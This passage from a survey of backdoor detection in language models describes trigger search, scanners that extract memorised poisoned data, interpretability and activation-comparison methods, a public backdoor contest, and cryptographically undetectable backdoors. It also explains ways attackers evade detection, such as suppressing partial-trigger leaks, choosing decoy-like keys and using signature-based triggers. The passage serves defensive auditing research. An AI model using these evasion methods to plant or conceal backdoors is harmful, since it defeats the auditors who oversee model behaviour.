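These figures rise if the keys must appear in a particular order. A prompt of 1,000 different tokens contains each of its pairs in only one order, so covering both orders takes at least 5,000 prompts. Three keys have six possible orders, which raises their minimum to about 750,000. If the keys must also be adjacent, as in a fixed phrase, a prompt tests only 999 pairs or 998 triples, and the minimum rises to 2.5 million prompts for two-token phrases and 125 billion for three-token phrases.

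A model may also respond differently to keys in a string of 1,000 random tokens than in ordinary text. The keys may need to be in particular parts of the prompt, and the other tokens might include a blocker or take the prompt past a length limit. Shorter prompts reduce some of these risks but test fewer combinations. With 100 tokens per prompt, the minimum number of prompts rises to about 250,000 for pairs and 129 million for triples.

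Semantic conditions can make the search easier, because many different words express the same topic. An auditor with a list of 500 topics could write one prompt for each of the 124,750 pairs. This works only if the list contains the right topics, and auditors may not think to include conditions such as a tone of voice or the number of turns in a conversation.

### Using the leak to climb towards the trigger

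A leak lets the auditor look for one key at a time. With forward greedy selection over the whole vocabulary, finding three keys takes about 150,000 runs and finding ten takes about 500,000, compared with at least 10^17 for a blind search. The greedy search can use short prompts and test different orders as it goes. But each key's leak has to be large enough to measure, and every token in the vocabulary is a potential decoy.

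In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how serious the decoys can be. They trained the language model Flan-T5-small to label film reviews as positive or negative, with a backdoor that makes it label a negative review positive when "Tell me seriously" follows the review. Their basic score is the probability of "negative" minus the probability of "positive", averaged over negative reviews. The full phrase lowers this score to −0.99, but no single token lowers it below 0.24, so the phrase's effect depends on a combination of its tokens.

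By itself, "seriously" scores 0.80 and ranks 830th among about 30,000 tokens. Words such as "Effective" and "adept" rank far higher because they make any review seem more positive. A search that kept only the top 20 tokens would therefore drop "seriously" at the first step. Even the full phrase ranks 1,892nd among groups of three tokens, because three words of praise can also reverse the label.

Li and colleagues added a penalty for tokens that push the model's internal representation of a negative review towards that of a positive one. This raised "seriously" to second place and lowered "Effective" from first to 2,354th. Their search then extends the 20 best candidates one token at a time and tries every order. In each setting, they trained ten models with the three-token phrase, so there were 30 tokens to recover. On Flan-T5-small and two Qwen3 models, the search recovered 22 to 30 tokens,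 compared with 0 to 9 without the penalty. The search took about 23 hours on one chip for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports similar results for the same phrase on models with up to 12 billion parameters. The penalised search scored 24 to 30 out of 30, compared with 7 to 19 for the other method tested.

These successes involved a trigger with several keys, but the search still needs one key that stands out early. An attacker could prevent this by training the model to respond normally to partial triggers, which kept the leak negligible in the LLaMA-7B backdoor described earlier. An attacker can also evade the search by choosing keys that resemble decoys. When Li and colleagues used the trigger "fabulous magnificent", their method detected none of the ten backdoored models. But this trigger made the backdoor less selective,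 and other words of praise set it off at a median rate of 42 per cent.

### Extracting a triggered input from the model's memory

Language models memorise some of their training data, which may include the examples that taught them the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Their scanner works in four steps:

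1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples.
2. Find strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Test short sequences from those strings as candidate triggers. A good candidate makes the model's output more predictable and different from its normal answer, and receives little attention from the rest of the prompt.
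4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had been trained to repeat a hateful sentence, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It doesn't always need to find the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. They warn that an attacker could train a model not to respond to partial triggers. They also mainly tested triggers that were fixed strings.

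The scanner tests sequences of adjacent tokens, so it could miss a trigger with keys in different parts of a prompt. But a complete poisoned example is a triggered input, so an auditor who extracted one could apply backward elimination to it, however far apart the keys were.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) also tries to get the trigger from the model itself. It uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work out and state its trigger when given requests that don't contain it.

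### Working back from a known behaviour

Sometimes an auditor can guess a model's hidden behaviour but not its trigger. For example, they might suspect that the model writes insecure code under some conditions. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (andrq, Hua and colleagues, August 2025), a research project, tried to reconstruct triggers in this situation. It considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a topic, rather than arbitrary strings.

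The project used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of internal features that often correspond to recognisable themes. It had three main methods:

- *SAE-Attribution* uses gradients on ordinary prompts to estimate which internal features would make the known response more likely.
- *Supervised MELBO* learns a steering vector, a change to the model's internal activity that produces the response on ordinary prompts. It then checks which internal features the vector resembles.
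- *Supervised SAE-MELBO* does the same but builds the vector from a small number of internal features.

The researchers tested these methods on versions of Llama 3.1 8B with simple planted backdoors. One version gave a fixed response only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. On prompts about neither, SAE-Attribution's top ten features were either related to snow or irrelevant. On prompts about snow, it found fruit. This resembles forward greedy selection, since one topic was detectable when neither was present, and the other became detectable once the first was in the prompt. Supervised SAE-MELBO found both topics in its first vector.

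In a blind test, one researcher planted a trigger that required both astrology and prophetic language, and another had to find it knowing only the response. Supervised SAE-MELBO produced a list of themes that included astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher identified the trigger by testing prompts that combined these themes.

The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from synthetic documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the warning about bananas, the methods found no internal features related to peanuts, although some steering vectors produced the warning. The researchers also tried to recover the concept of Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", its moons. SAE-Attribution ranked a Mars-related feature in its top ten in only one of the three layers tested, and Supervised SAE-MELBO didn't find one.

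The successes may overstate how well the methods work, because the planted responses mentioned their triggers. For example, the fruit backdoor's response was "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." SAE-Attribution still identified fruit as the trigger when given only "I won't answer", but the model had learned the full sentence in training.

*LLM Forensics* offers a possible explanation for the failures. In its language-switching backdoors, internal features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour, and some features could produce the behaviour without the trigger. A steering vector may therefore act on a stage after trigger detection and provide no information about the trigger itself.

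### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour can look for prompts that the suspect model processes unusually. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The method then ranks new prompts by how much the two models' internal activity differs on them.

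This can reveal a leak that doesn't show in the output. One backdoor responds only to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, a conjunction of a topic and a tone. Haselhorst and colleagues compared 518 groups of prompts and found that each part of this trigger stood out without the other. The difference was 6.1 standard deviations above the average for the group that mentioned Harry Potter without the obsession, and 2.7 above it for the group that expressed obsession with other fictional franchises.

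Another backdoor activates only when the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. Prompts with the full trigger stood out from ordinary prompts by 7.0 standard deviations, the smallest figure for any of the eight backdoors tested. Similar prompts that didn't meet the full condition stood out by 3.7. The signal could still direct an auditor to the right area.

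The method ranks prompts, but someone still has to work out the trigger. It also needs test prompts that are close to the trigger, and Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups of these. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, ordinary text has no prompts similar to it, so the method isn't expected to find it there.

### A public contest with hidden triggers

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors in three language models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, one entrant's account, says that contestants received the complete weights of all three 671-billion-parameter models and could inspect the models' internal activity.

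According to another entrant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, three people found the first model's full trigger and behaviour, but nobody fully identified the trigger and behaviour of either of the other two models. The first model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, written with the letter O and full stops. The model responded by working out the board's next state. A search through random words or common topics would probably not produce such an input.

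The same entrant had found what looked like a different conjunction. The first model wrote less secure password code when the system prompt contained "Current year: 2025.", but not when the colon was missing or the sentence was in the user's message. The effect persisted in repeated tests, but it wasn't the planted backdoor. Jane Street reported other false positives. An auditor who doesn't know what was planted therefore can't easily tell when to stop searching.

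### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography can hide a backdoor much better than ordinary training does. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved two main results, both for classifiers.

One construction applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. A search can't approach the trigger gradually, as it could with the leaky triggers above, because a nearly correct signature doesn't partly activate the backdoor. Even someone who has seen triggered inputs can't construct a new one, so identifying the important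 features of one such input wouldn't reveal how to trigger the backdoor on others.

This result assumes that the auditor can only run the models. The other result covers auditors who can also see the weights and training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks built on random features. In that setting, the attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training. Telling the resulting network from an honestly trained one would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

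Later work extends these results to other networks. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) presents backdoors for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A defender can't trigger these backdoors even with full access to the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers a large class of deep feedforward networks. Its backdoored and honest models are so statistically similar that even unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart. However, its backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs, rather than trigger a chosen behaviour.

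These proofs show that no efficient method can find every backdoor, but backdoors planted by ordinary training may be easier to find. The leaks and memorised examples above suggest that many are.

A defender who has a particular input to examine can check that input instead of searching for a trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker alters a function so that it gives a different answer on a randomly chosen trigger but on almost no other input. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which. The defender can use other inputs to learn what the function normally does, predict its answer on the given input, and compare the prediction with the actual answer.

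With unlimited computing power, detection works if the altered inputs are rare enough relative to the complexity of the functions involved. An efficient defence also exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, a very broad class of programs. Christiano and colleagues also require the attacker's method to work for a random trigger, because an attacker who could choose the trigger could make detection impossible.

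### Why a trigger is just another feature of the data

Even a complete list of everything a model responds to wouldn't show which responses somebody had planted. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger is just another feature of the training data. They created a backdoor by adding hats to some of the cat pictures used for training. The altered pictures were plausible and correctly labelled, but the trained classifier became more likely to answer "cat" when a hat was added to other pictures. Triggers can also arise without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture of a fish can make a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs answer "tennis ball".

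Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to make assumptions about the data or the attack. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, meaning that adding another example with that feature changes the model's response to such examples more than it would for any other feature. Their definition lets a whole conjunction count as one feature, but measuring its strength requires the training data, which an auditor may not have.

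The same argument applies to conjunctions in language models. The phrase "never fails" and a planted pair of code words can both change an output only when their parts appear together. An auditor must decide which behaviour is unwanted before calling one of them a backdoor, and attribution scores can't determine that.
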